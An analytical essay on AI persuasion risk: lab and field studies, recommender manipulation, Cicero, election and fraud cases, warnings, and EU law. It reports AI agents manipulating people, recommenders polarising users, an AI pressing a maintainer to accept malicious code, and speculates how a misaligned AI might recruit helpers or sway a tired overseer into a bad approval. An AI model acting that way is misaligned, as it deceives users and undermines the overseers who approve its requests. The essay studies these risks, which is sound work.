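By the standard of severe harm, persuasion comes last. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It issued its first "High" rating for biology in July 2025 and its first for cybersecurity in February 2026. No comparable finding exists for persuasion, partly because OpenAI had stopped looking for one, at least under this framework. The lack of a rating is therefore weak evidence that persuasion poses no severe risk.

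### Whether persuasion was just easier to test

Persuasion would have appeared in published research before hacking or biology skills even if models had gained all three at the same time, because it was easier to test. In 2022, anyone with a few thousand dollars could use a survey website to measure how well GPT-3 persuaded people. To test a model's hacking skills, someone has to connect it to a computer with the right tools and let it act, read the result and try again. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o up to 30 rounds of this per attempt, and o1 up to 60. For its biology tests, OpenAI needed specialists to write the questions and a version of GPT-4o that would answer dangerous ones without refusing, which few university departments could have arranged.

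This can't explain everything, because OpenAI tested GPT-4o in all four categories for the same report. The model failed 99% of the professional hacking challenges, but its political persuasion beat professional articles in a quarter of the comparisons. This is the best evidence that persuasion was once ahead, though it comes from one company and compares the model with articles rather than with skilled people who can answer back. It does suggest that persuasion had a real lead when measured against professional work in mid-2024, and that hacking had closed much of the gap by 2026.

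The difficulty of testing can also make persuasion seem to have developed later than it did. Recruiting world-class debaters and training them for hours costs much more than recruiting ordinary people as opponents. Nobody had published a comparison between models and such debaters before 2026, so models may have become more persuasive than experts well before anyone checked.

### A skill without a sharp line

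A break-in either works or it doesn't, and someone trying to make a pathogen either succeeds or fails. With persuasion, each additional point of effect makes a campaign somewhat more useful, and there is no obvious level at which the danger begins. For a skill that improves steadily, the date of arrival depends heavily on where we draw the line:

change in arrival date = distance between the two thresholds ÷ rate of improvement

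Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether persuasion or hacking became dangerous first, because they set different thresholds for danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's persuasive effect rises by 2.5 points a year, and one researcher calls 5 points dangerous while the other says 15. Their dates for dangerous persuasion will be (15 − 5) ÷ 2.5 = 4 years apart. If success at a set of hacking tasks rises by 60 percentage points a year, and they set their thresholds at 10% and 50%, their dates for dangerous hacking will be (50 − 10) ÷ 60 of a year apart, or eight months.

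The contrast is easy to overstate, because scores on hacking tests also rise gradually as models solve more of the challenges, and OpenAI's advisers use judgement in deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. But dangerous hacking ability is easier to define than dangerous persuasive ability. Barnes tried to define the latter in 2021 with her description of "highly competent persuasion", but none of the studies in the table tested for it.

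### Altman's forecast three years on

Altman's October 2023 forecast that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence has held up fairly well so far. In typed conversations with strangers, models were more persuasive than every group of experts researchers tested them against. When limited to human writing speed, they only matched coached debaters. But it seems right to count speed as part of the skill, since nobody will slow down a system in real use.

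Superhuman general intelligence doesn't seem to have arrived. OpenAI would rate a model "Critical" for AI self-improvement if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, a lower bar than surpassing people at nearly everything. The "Critical" rating OpenAI announced in September 2026 was for cybersecurity.

Still, the forecast was fairly safe. If superhuman general intelligence means being better than people at nearly everything, it almost certainly includes superhuman persuasion, so persuasion could hardly arrive later. The risky part was the claim that persuasion would arrive "well before" general intelligence, which nobody can judge until such intelligence exists.

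OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks less than eighteen months after Altman made the forecast. The forecast could still be right, since a skill can arrive early and do too little damage, or do it too slowly, to count as a severe risk. But it gives little support to the idea that persuasion comes before other *dangerous* capabilities. A 2023 prediction that superhuman hacking would come well before superhuman general intelligence would now be about as well supported as Altman's.

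## How agents without language can influence people

A slot machine keeps people putting in coins without arguing with them, so the contrast step is wrong if it means that an AI without language can't influence people at all. It could still be true in a narrower sense. Perhaps such an agent can't give people reasons or tell them lies. Or perhaps it can influence people only in situations where it has already learned how they behave, while a language model can influence strangers on unfamiliar subjects straight away.

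### Steering choices with rewards and timing

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AI agents to push people towards particular behaviour in three simple games. The agents couldn't send messages. An agent learning by trial and error needs far more attempts than people would sit through, so the researchers had each one practise on a simulation:

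1. People play the game normally while the researchers record their choices.
2. A neural network learns to predict a person's next choice from what they have done and seen so far.
3. The agent plays against this network over and over, and training rewards it when the network behaves as the researchers want people to behave.
4. The trained agent plays against new people.

| Game | What the agent controlled | People behind the simulation | People tested | Result |
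|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which choices would win a reward | 484 | 157 | People chose the agent's square 70% of the time, against 50% with no preference |
| Pressing a key or holding back | The order of the pictures | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | How much to pay back | 232 | 209 with a selfish agent, 155 with a fair one | The selfish agent earned more than the fair one, and the fair one left a smaller gap in earnings |

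In the first game, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if they had won. The agent's goal was to get them to pick one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it couldn't just put all the rewards on that square. Instead, it placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it. Some people would try the other square once, win nothing and switch back, so the agent learned to put a reward there just after they had left.

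From what these people could see, the agent's square gave better rewards, so it made sense to prefer it. But the agent had hidden evidence to the contrary. Misrepresenting the rewards this way seems to count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even though the agent stated nothing. So an agent can mislead people without words, at least about things it controls.

The second game has less to do with persuasion. People saw 350 pictures and had to press a key for the common one and hold back for the rare one. The agent set the order in advance, without knowing how each person was doing. It put more of the rare pictures towards the end, where people in the original data had made more mistakes. It didn't put them all there, probably because a long run of rare pictures would have kept people alert. The 2.2 extra errors are an increase of about 23%.

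The investment game comes closest to a con. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the agent decided how much to return. The selfish agent repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Its early repayments worked much like a promise of later ones. The fair agent used the same method to even out the earnings. If someone invested 10 units, for example, the agent returned roughly a third of the tripled 30, which left both sides with 20.

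All four agents influenced people whose choices had not been used in training. But each game needed its own data and training, and an agent that has learned where to hide smiley faces can't use that skill to attract investments. The agents' success also depended on how the other player learned. Against the researchers' simulated humans, a two-squares agent trained on a standard learning algorithm succeeded only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the agent trained on those simulated humans.

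The data from the key-pressing game probably cost only a few hundred dollars, since the 770 participants each earned 40 cents plus any winnings. A designer who knows enough about people may not need such data. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to see whether psychological principles or quantitative models were better for steering people in the two-option game.

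Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote the winning entry by hand, assuming that people like regularity (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025). It rewarded the favoured option in an easily followed pattern and broke the pattern whenever someone tried the other option. People chose the favoured option 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure for Dezfouli and colleagues' trained agent, though the two results come from separate experiments. The steering seems to have cost people money, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average and the rest won 24.6.

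Dezfouli called his research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in *AI's influence on human decision making* (2021), a press release from his employer, CSIRO. The experiments don't establish anything that dramatic, because people had little reason to care which square they picked and no reason to suspect that anyone wanted them to pick a particular one.

### Feeds that gain by changing their users

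A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees, and developers usually train it to increase engagement, such as clicks. If they train it to maximise clicks over a long period, it may get more clicks by changing what users like so that they are easier to please. Changing what users like does not help a system trained to win only the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small simulation of this. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side gradually makes people keener on their own side, and capped the chance of a click at 75%. Suppose that ten opposing posts are enough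 to reach the cap (an invented figure). Then the expected number of clicks is:

left-wing posts throughout: 30 × 0.40 = 12

ten right-wing posts, then twenty left-wing posts: 10 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.75 = 16

The recommender gives up three clicks early on and gains seven later.

The trained recommender found a strategy of this sort by trial and error. With both left-wing and right-wing users, it first identified the user's politics, then showed mostly opposing posts for a while, and spent the second half showing posts the user now liked even more. It used the same strategy on simulated users that weren't in its training. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it mostly showed them what they already preferred. A simple policy that showed random posts for the first third and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many clicks. The recommender could therefore have done well without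 deliberately polarising users, but training repeatedly led it to do so.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how such a strategy affects users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same content by the users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The long-term recommender's users had come to enjoy content they wouldn't have valued at the start.

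People's interests also change for good reasons, so a recommender shouldn't keep them fixed. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimated how preferences would develop if people saw random recommendations, and trained a recommender to score well by those preferences, users' original preferences and their current ones. Its score by users' original preferences rose to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that earns money from engagement might be reluctant to accept that 30% drop.

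In both simulations, the researchers designed the users so that manipulating them could increase the recommender's reward. The results show that a recommender can learn to manipulate users without being told to, much as language models can when developers train them on user approval, but they don't show that real feeds do this.

Evidence from real users supports parts of the argument. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their mood, beliefs or preferences. They also cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others on training recommenders for long-term results. These findings do not show whether a recommender has learned to change people because the change raises engagement. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

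If someone clicks on more and more political posts, the recommender may have changed their interests or merely discovered them, and clicks alone can't show which. A better test would randomly assign users to a long-term or a short-sighted recommender, then ask about their interests in a survey outside the feed. Without that comparison, a change in people's opinions would be ambiguous, since a short-sighted system can shift opinions by accident. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender also changed what people wanted, but less than the long-term one did.

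A feed also complicates the idea of influence without language, because most of what it ranks is language. A recommender that responds only to clicks can still learn to show more people a post that makes them angry, so it can spread arguments and lies it can't read. But somebody has to write them first. The recommender can't answer a user's particular objection unless a suitable answer already exists and the system can find it.

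### Diplomacy with and without messages

The board game Diplomacy allows a more direct test of what language adds, because people play it both with and without messages. Seven players each control a European power and compete for supply centres, the regions that count as points. In the usual version, they negotiate before submitting their moves, but their promises aren't binding. In the silent version, players can still show goodwill through their moves, for instance by supporting another player's army.

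Meta's Cicero plays the version of Diplomacy with negotiation. Its planning system predicts what the other players will do and chooses moves, and its language model writes messages to suit those plans. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

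In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch questions how much Cicero's dialogue contributed to its success, as opposed to its planning. Diplomacy experts had judged about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game. The Washington Post, by contrast, called Cicero adept at negotiation and trickery.

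Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in two ways in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). First, they had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four had to play silently. The messages were either Cicero's normal ones, messages limited to game moves, or random messages from old games. Messages limited to game moves did best, with an estimated gain of 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France rather than Russia made a much larger difference, of 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

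This comparison may understate the value of language, because copies of Cicero are hard to persuade. The second test therefore used people. Cicero played 24 games against two to four humans at a time and won 20 of them. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they were planning, which allowed the researchers to define persuasion precisely. Player j has been persuaded to make a move if:

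someone suggested the move to j, it was not in j's original plan, and j made it

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages. People's attempts on other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's succeeded 10.9%. Cicero still won most of the games, which suggests that it won mainly through better tactics.

Poor arguments may not explain the whole gap in persuasion. The players knew that an AI was taking part, and by the end of a game they were fairly good at identifying it. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages, twice the rate for messages from people, even though Cicero seems to have broken its commitments less often than the human players did. The same messages might have been more persuasive coming from a person. Also, about a fifth of the successes reported by the software that detected persuasion were mistaken.

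Wongkamjan and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gray and colleagues that reported human-level play by an agent in the version of Diplomacy without messages. But the agent's opponents couldn't send messages either. If the other six players could negotiate with one another, they might well gang up on a silent agent. To measure how much language helps, researchers would need to enter the same planning system in games against negotiating humans, sometimes letting it send messages and sometimes not.

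Cicero is also a dated example of a talking agent. The language models that beat champion debaters appeared about three years later, and Cicero's model mostly wrote about moves its planner had already chosen. Cicero's results show that an AI can win a game about negotiation without being especially persuasive. They are weaker evidence of how much a strong persuader could gain in Diplomacy, or in a setting where good moves matter less.

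### What words make possible

The selfish agent in the investment game had to give away money for several rounds before people trusted it. With language, it could have promised in the first round to return half of everything, before giving away any money. This might not have worked as well, since a repayment is better evidence of good intentions than a promise. But an agent with language can make promises or tell lies about next year, people who aren't present, or things that don't exist, whereas the wordless agent could suggest only that it would keep paying.

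In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to argue about 707 political issues without collecting separate training data for each. Dezfouli and colleagues needed data from hundreds of people for each of their three games, and none of the resulting agents could have argued about a political issue. A language model learns about people in general from pretraining, and it can apply that knowledge to people it has never encountered and subjects nobody prepared it for.

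Language also lets an agent ask for something. This may be the most important difference, because rewards and rankings mostly work on behaviour that people already show. To encourage a choice with rewards, an agent has to wait for the person to make it and then reward it, usually many times. This method suits the two-squares game, which has only two options and plenty of chances to repeat them. It would be very hard to get an engineer to reveal a password this way, which the engineer may never have done before and needs to do only once. A language model can simply ask, as the agent in AISI's test did when it pressed a stranger to accept malicious code.

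A request is also easy to refuse, and that stranger did refuse. A person steering between two squares never gets a request, so they have nothing to refuse. For gradual changes in habits, a wordless agent may therefore be more effective than one that argues.

### Influence that leaves nothing to read

A conversation leaves a transcript that someone can read later to check the claims and compare the promises with what happened, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did with the messages and moves in Diplomacy. A transcript doesn't ensure that people detect lies at the time, but it preserves the lies so that they can be found later. Human players in those games reported telling each other 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients correctly identified five.

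A record of rewards or rankings is harder to judge. Each smiley face in the two-squares game was a real reward, and each post in a feed may be ordinary. The manipulation is in the order and timing, which one user can't see. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, write that no practical method exists for detecting whether a system is covertly steering people with rewards. They propose fitting a small neural network to each user's behaviour and checking whether the person's predicted response to going unrewarded has drifted outside the normal range. They developed the method on games like those of Dezfouli and colleagues. A real feed would be much harder, since people's interests change for many reasons.

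A recommender system can influence a very large number of people a little at a time, without anyone reading a suspicious sentence. Language models are therefore not obviously the greater risk when the concern is influence that nobody notices.

An agent trained without language may also gain it later. In Cicero, developers attached a language model to a planning system, and language models are now far better and easier to obtain. A planning system that had never learned to write could use one to put its requests into words. Any safety gained by leaving language out therefore lasts only until someone connects the agent to a language model.

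The original claim that agents without language would lack this way of manipulating people is too broad. They can influence and even mislead people through the options, rewards or content they control, usually after they or their designers have learned how people respond. But they lack a general way to get a stranger to do something new. A chess program in a sealed box would have especially little influence, since it could neither ask its keeper to open the door nor reward the keeper for doing so.

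## From changed opinions to real-world power

To win an election with a persuasive chatbot, a campaign has to reach voters, keep them talking and change their beliefs. The change then has to last, the voters have to act on it, and their votes have to affect the result. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the change in belief, because researchers pay people to take part and ask for their opinions straight afterwards.

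### How small shares multiply

Suppose a campaign shows a million voters an advert inviting them to talk to its chatbot. All the shares in this table are invented, and each applies to the people who got through the step before:

| Step | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a conversation | 2% | 20,000 |
| Stays long enough to hear the arguments | 50% | 10,000 |
| Changes their mind | 10% | 1,000 |
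| Still holds the new view on election day | 20% | 200 |
| Votes accordingly | 50% | 100 |
| Lives where the result is close | 10% | 10 |

A million adverts produce 10 useful votes. The campaign would get 20 if the chatbot were twice as persuasive, and 500 if everyone who saw the advert started a conversation.

Ben Tappin, who worked on the Levers study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that real campaigns follow this pattern. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A mediocre message with a huge audience therefore usually has a larger total effect than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience.

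The result looks very different if the persuader is an assistant that people already use. Say that 30% of the million voters discuss politics with it once a month. As before, each conversation convinces 10% of the people who don't already agree, and 40% of those who agree still do a month later. Then:

share convinced = 0.4 × last month's share + 10% × (1 − 0.4 × last month's share)

The share rises from 10% after one conversation to 13.6% after two, and levels off at about 15.6%. If the last conversation takes place just before the election, the assistant gains:

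1,000,000 × 30% × 15.6% × 50% × 10% = 2,340 votes

That is 234 times as many votes, from a system that is no more persuasive in any one conversation. Most of the difference comes from reach, since 30% of voters hear the assistant's arguments and only 1% hear the chatbot's. Timing accounts for much of the rest. A single conversation on the eve of the election would leave 10% of people convinced on election day, compared with 2% in the first example. Repetition has the smallest effect, raising that 10% to 15.6%.

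The calculation also assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media build up over several exposures. But in a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring to read and became less likely to support climate action, while those who trusted scientists became more likely to support it. An assistant that keeps returning to politics could similarly win over the users who trust it and annoy everyone else.

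### The case for calm

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments but calls this the "easy" part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

He and Sacha Altay argue this more fully in *Don't Panic Yet*, drawing on decades of research into political campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They also ran nine new experiments, and the average effect was again zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and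 found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

Showing people political adverts repeatedly has also had little effect. One campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months. Its effects on turnout were small, and the researchers could detect them only because the experiment was so large.

These results are good evidence against the idea that cheaper political messages will swing elections. They are weaker evidence about AI conversations, because an advert can't answer questions, and AI conversations changed opinions more than adverts did in several experiments. General elections are also unusually hard to influence, because most voters have known the parties for years and hear from both sides. An obscure local ballot measure might be much easier to influence. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that debating with everyone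 in an American town of 50,000 people would cost around $50, if they could all be reached online, and notes that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%.

In 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, language models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. This counts against another suggestion by Simon and Altay, that models may persuade best when the evidence supports their argument, though the suggestion was reasonable when they made it.

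Competition is another reason to be less worried. If both parties in an election use equally persuasive models and reach the same voters, their effects should largely cancel out. But this doesn't protect the victim of a romance scam, or an employee making a decision alone with an AI, because no second chatbot is arguing against the first.

### What a conversation costs

In early 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues) considered both the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot and the effect of the conversation. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates or campaign adverts. In the experiment with a follow-up, both the chatbot and the video raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was 5 points about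 a month later.

They then tried to find people to talk to the chatbot:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants from a survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The cost per vote is based on each conversation adding 0.05 votes, as the five-point lasting effect would imply. For comparison, the estimated cost of persuading a voter with YouTube adverts is $100.

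The chatbot therefore looks cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how well survey results carry over to real life. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect outside the survey and that adverts would keep only 1% of theirs. That was the lowest figure any of the 12 experts they consulted had given. At $50 per thousand views, the cost of a vote from adverts is:

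$0.05 ÷ (5% × share of the effect that remains)

If adverts keep 1% of their effect, this cost is $100. The median expert expected them to keep 14%, which makes it about $7. Adverts are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if they keep more than about 2% of their effect. It makes sense to discount adverts more heavily, because people who choose to type replies to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video. But the chatbot would be the better buy only if it kept a share of its effect roughly fifty times as large as the share adverts keep.

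The response rate was a bigger obstacle than the price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the team's advert offering $1, fewer than one in a hundred (73) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. The survey website had only around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes.

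Models have become more persuasive since then. A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would halve the cost per vote, but it wouldn't make people more likely to click on an invitation to discuss the minimum wage.

### Acting without changing one's mind

The chain from reach to votes depends on people first changing their minds and then acting on their new beliefs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes behaviour this way in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

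Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus.

The researchers then compared different versions of the AI persuader. The first experiment had 15, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. The versions that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Among the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Giving facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could choose freely among all the strategies.

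These results don't establish that opinions and actions are unrelated. The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show whether an individual who changed their mind was more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. And every strategy increased signing by a similar amount, so there was little variation in signing to correlate with changes in opinion.

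An exploratory analysis offers a plausible explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI seems to have got supporters to do something they agreed with but hadn't yet done. A campaign that wants this kind of help doesn't need to change anyone's mind or make the change last, which are two of the hardest steps in the chain. But this help may be of little use to a cause that has no supporters.

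These results also make it harder to draw conclusions from the much larger body of research on opinions. AI conversations with more facts tend to shift opinions further, but limiting those facts might not stop an AI from getting people to act. In the charity experiment, Claude relied on facts about what a donation achieves rather than facts about the issue.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the participants were a captive audience. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are also small requests. An agent that wanted someone to leak a password would be asking for much more.

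### A few people instead of millions

Simon's argument is about mass persuasion, which a misaligned AI may not need. It might instead need someone to rent it a server, a few people to run errands, some money, or one overseer who approves a request that should have been refused. We can learn little about any of these from the average effect on a population, because that average could be near zero even if a few people were persuaded to do almost anything.

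For instance, suppose an AI talks to ten million people and one in a million would agree to help it with something harmful. It would have ten potential helpers. But it couldn't find them by asking everyone, because even if only one in a thousand of the others reported the request, its developer would receive about 10,000 complaints. The AI would have to work out who was likely to agree before it asked. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do something similar with simulated users. Their model singled out the 2% who would reward harmful advice.

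An AI that people already talk to also has less trouble getting their attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Whoever controls a popular assistant therefore already has an audience that a political campaign would have to pay for adverts to reach. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is generally sceptical about mass persuasion by AI, and expects that most people will go on reading little political news. But it warns that governments with control over AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology itself. Users would then come across propaganda while asking about something else.

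An overseer at an AI company is even easier to reach, because reading what the model writes is part of the job. But the experiments measured how much people's opinions changed on policies they mostly had no responsibility for. An overseer can consult colleagues and check records, and has a career to lose, all of which should make a bad approval less likely. However, a tired overseer with hundreds of approvals to get through may not consult anyone, check the records or think about the consequences.

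So the sceptics are probably right about elections, at least for campaigns that have to recruit their listeners, but we can learn little from their evidence about persuading a few well-chosen targets.

### Attempts and effects outside experiments

People have tried to use AI for covert influence. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five operations that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles, and said the models didn't seem to have meaningfully increased the operations' reach. *Don't Panic Yet* similarly concludes that AI mattered much less in that year's elections than familiar problems such as politicians' own lies. Both assessments predate the models that beat champion debaters.

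King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes how an operation could run newer, freely available models on its own computer and give each automated account a lasting identity, such as a middle-aged woman with particular political views. These accounts could persist across platforms and elections. The automated agents became more convincing and more ideologically focused when the researchers required them to argue back. This shows what such an operation could produce, but not that voters would believe it.

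Fraud can provide clearer evidence of an effect, because victims lose money. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to impersonate the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The crime fits the argument about small numbers of targets, since the criminals had to deceive only one employee with access to the company's accounts. But the deception depended on fake faces and voices, and people probably planned it, so the case doesn't show that a language model could have talked the employee into the transfer.

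The AI agent that pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code came closest to an attempt by an AI acting on its own initiative, but the maintainer refused. The covert experiment on r/changemyview did affect real people, judging by the deltas they awarded, but it only changed their opinions, in a forum where people had asked for that.

### Labels, warnings and approvals

Telling people that an AI wrote a text does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

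Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same with live conversations. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information.

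Another group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label, so they hadn't simply given up on the conversation.

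This result is useful for regulating honest campaigns, but less so against a swindler, who won't publish the chatbot's instructions, or a misaligned AI, whose developer doesn't know what it is trying to do.

A general warning avoids that problem because nobody has to know the AI's aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade people and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which way the model would argue worked no better than the general warning. The warnings didn't significantly reduce overall trust in AI, so people don't seem to have started distrusting everything a chatbot told them.

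The experiments haven't yet been peer reviewed, and in absolute terms the reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale. People read the warning just before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that disclosures may lose their effect as users get used to them, and the same could easily happen to a warning seen every day. Warning people only when something suspicious happens may avoid this. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative messages from a chatbot, but complied less after a well-timed warning.

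Some indirect evidence suggests that limiting the length of an AI's messages would make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write as briefly and slowly as human debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than they were, though a word limit alone might have less effect. Such a limit would also make an assistant worse at explaining a medical test or a tax form, and criminals could ignore it.

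Requiring a second person's approval limits what one persuaded person can do, so it doesn't depend on every user resisting persuasion. An approval rule kept the malicious code out in AISI's test. That is a single incident, but banks and laboratories use the same principle against human fraud. The rule works best when the second person examines the payment or the code itself, not just the AI's argument for it.

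### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

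The ban leaves out a great deal. A chatbot that changes people's opinions with a one-sided list of true facts would probably not break it. If a sales assistant talks a customer out of $270, the customer may not have suffered significant harm, though consumer law might still help them.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, a kind of disclosure that made no difference in the experiments. A separate EU regulation requires political adverts to name their sponsors and, if they are targeted using personal data, to explain how their audience was chosen. But as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, that regulation doesn't cover chatbots.

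The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so if a model manipulated the people deciding whether to release it, the ban in Article 5 would usually not apply yet. The EU's code of practice is more relevant at that stage.
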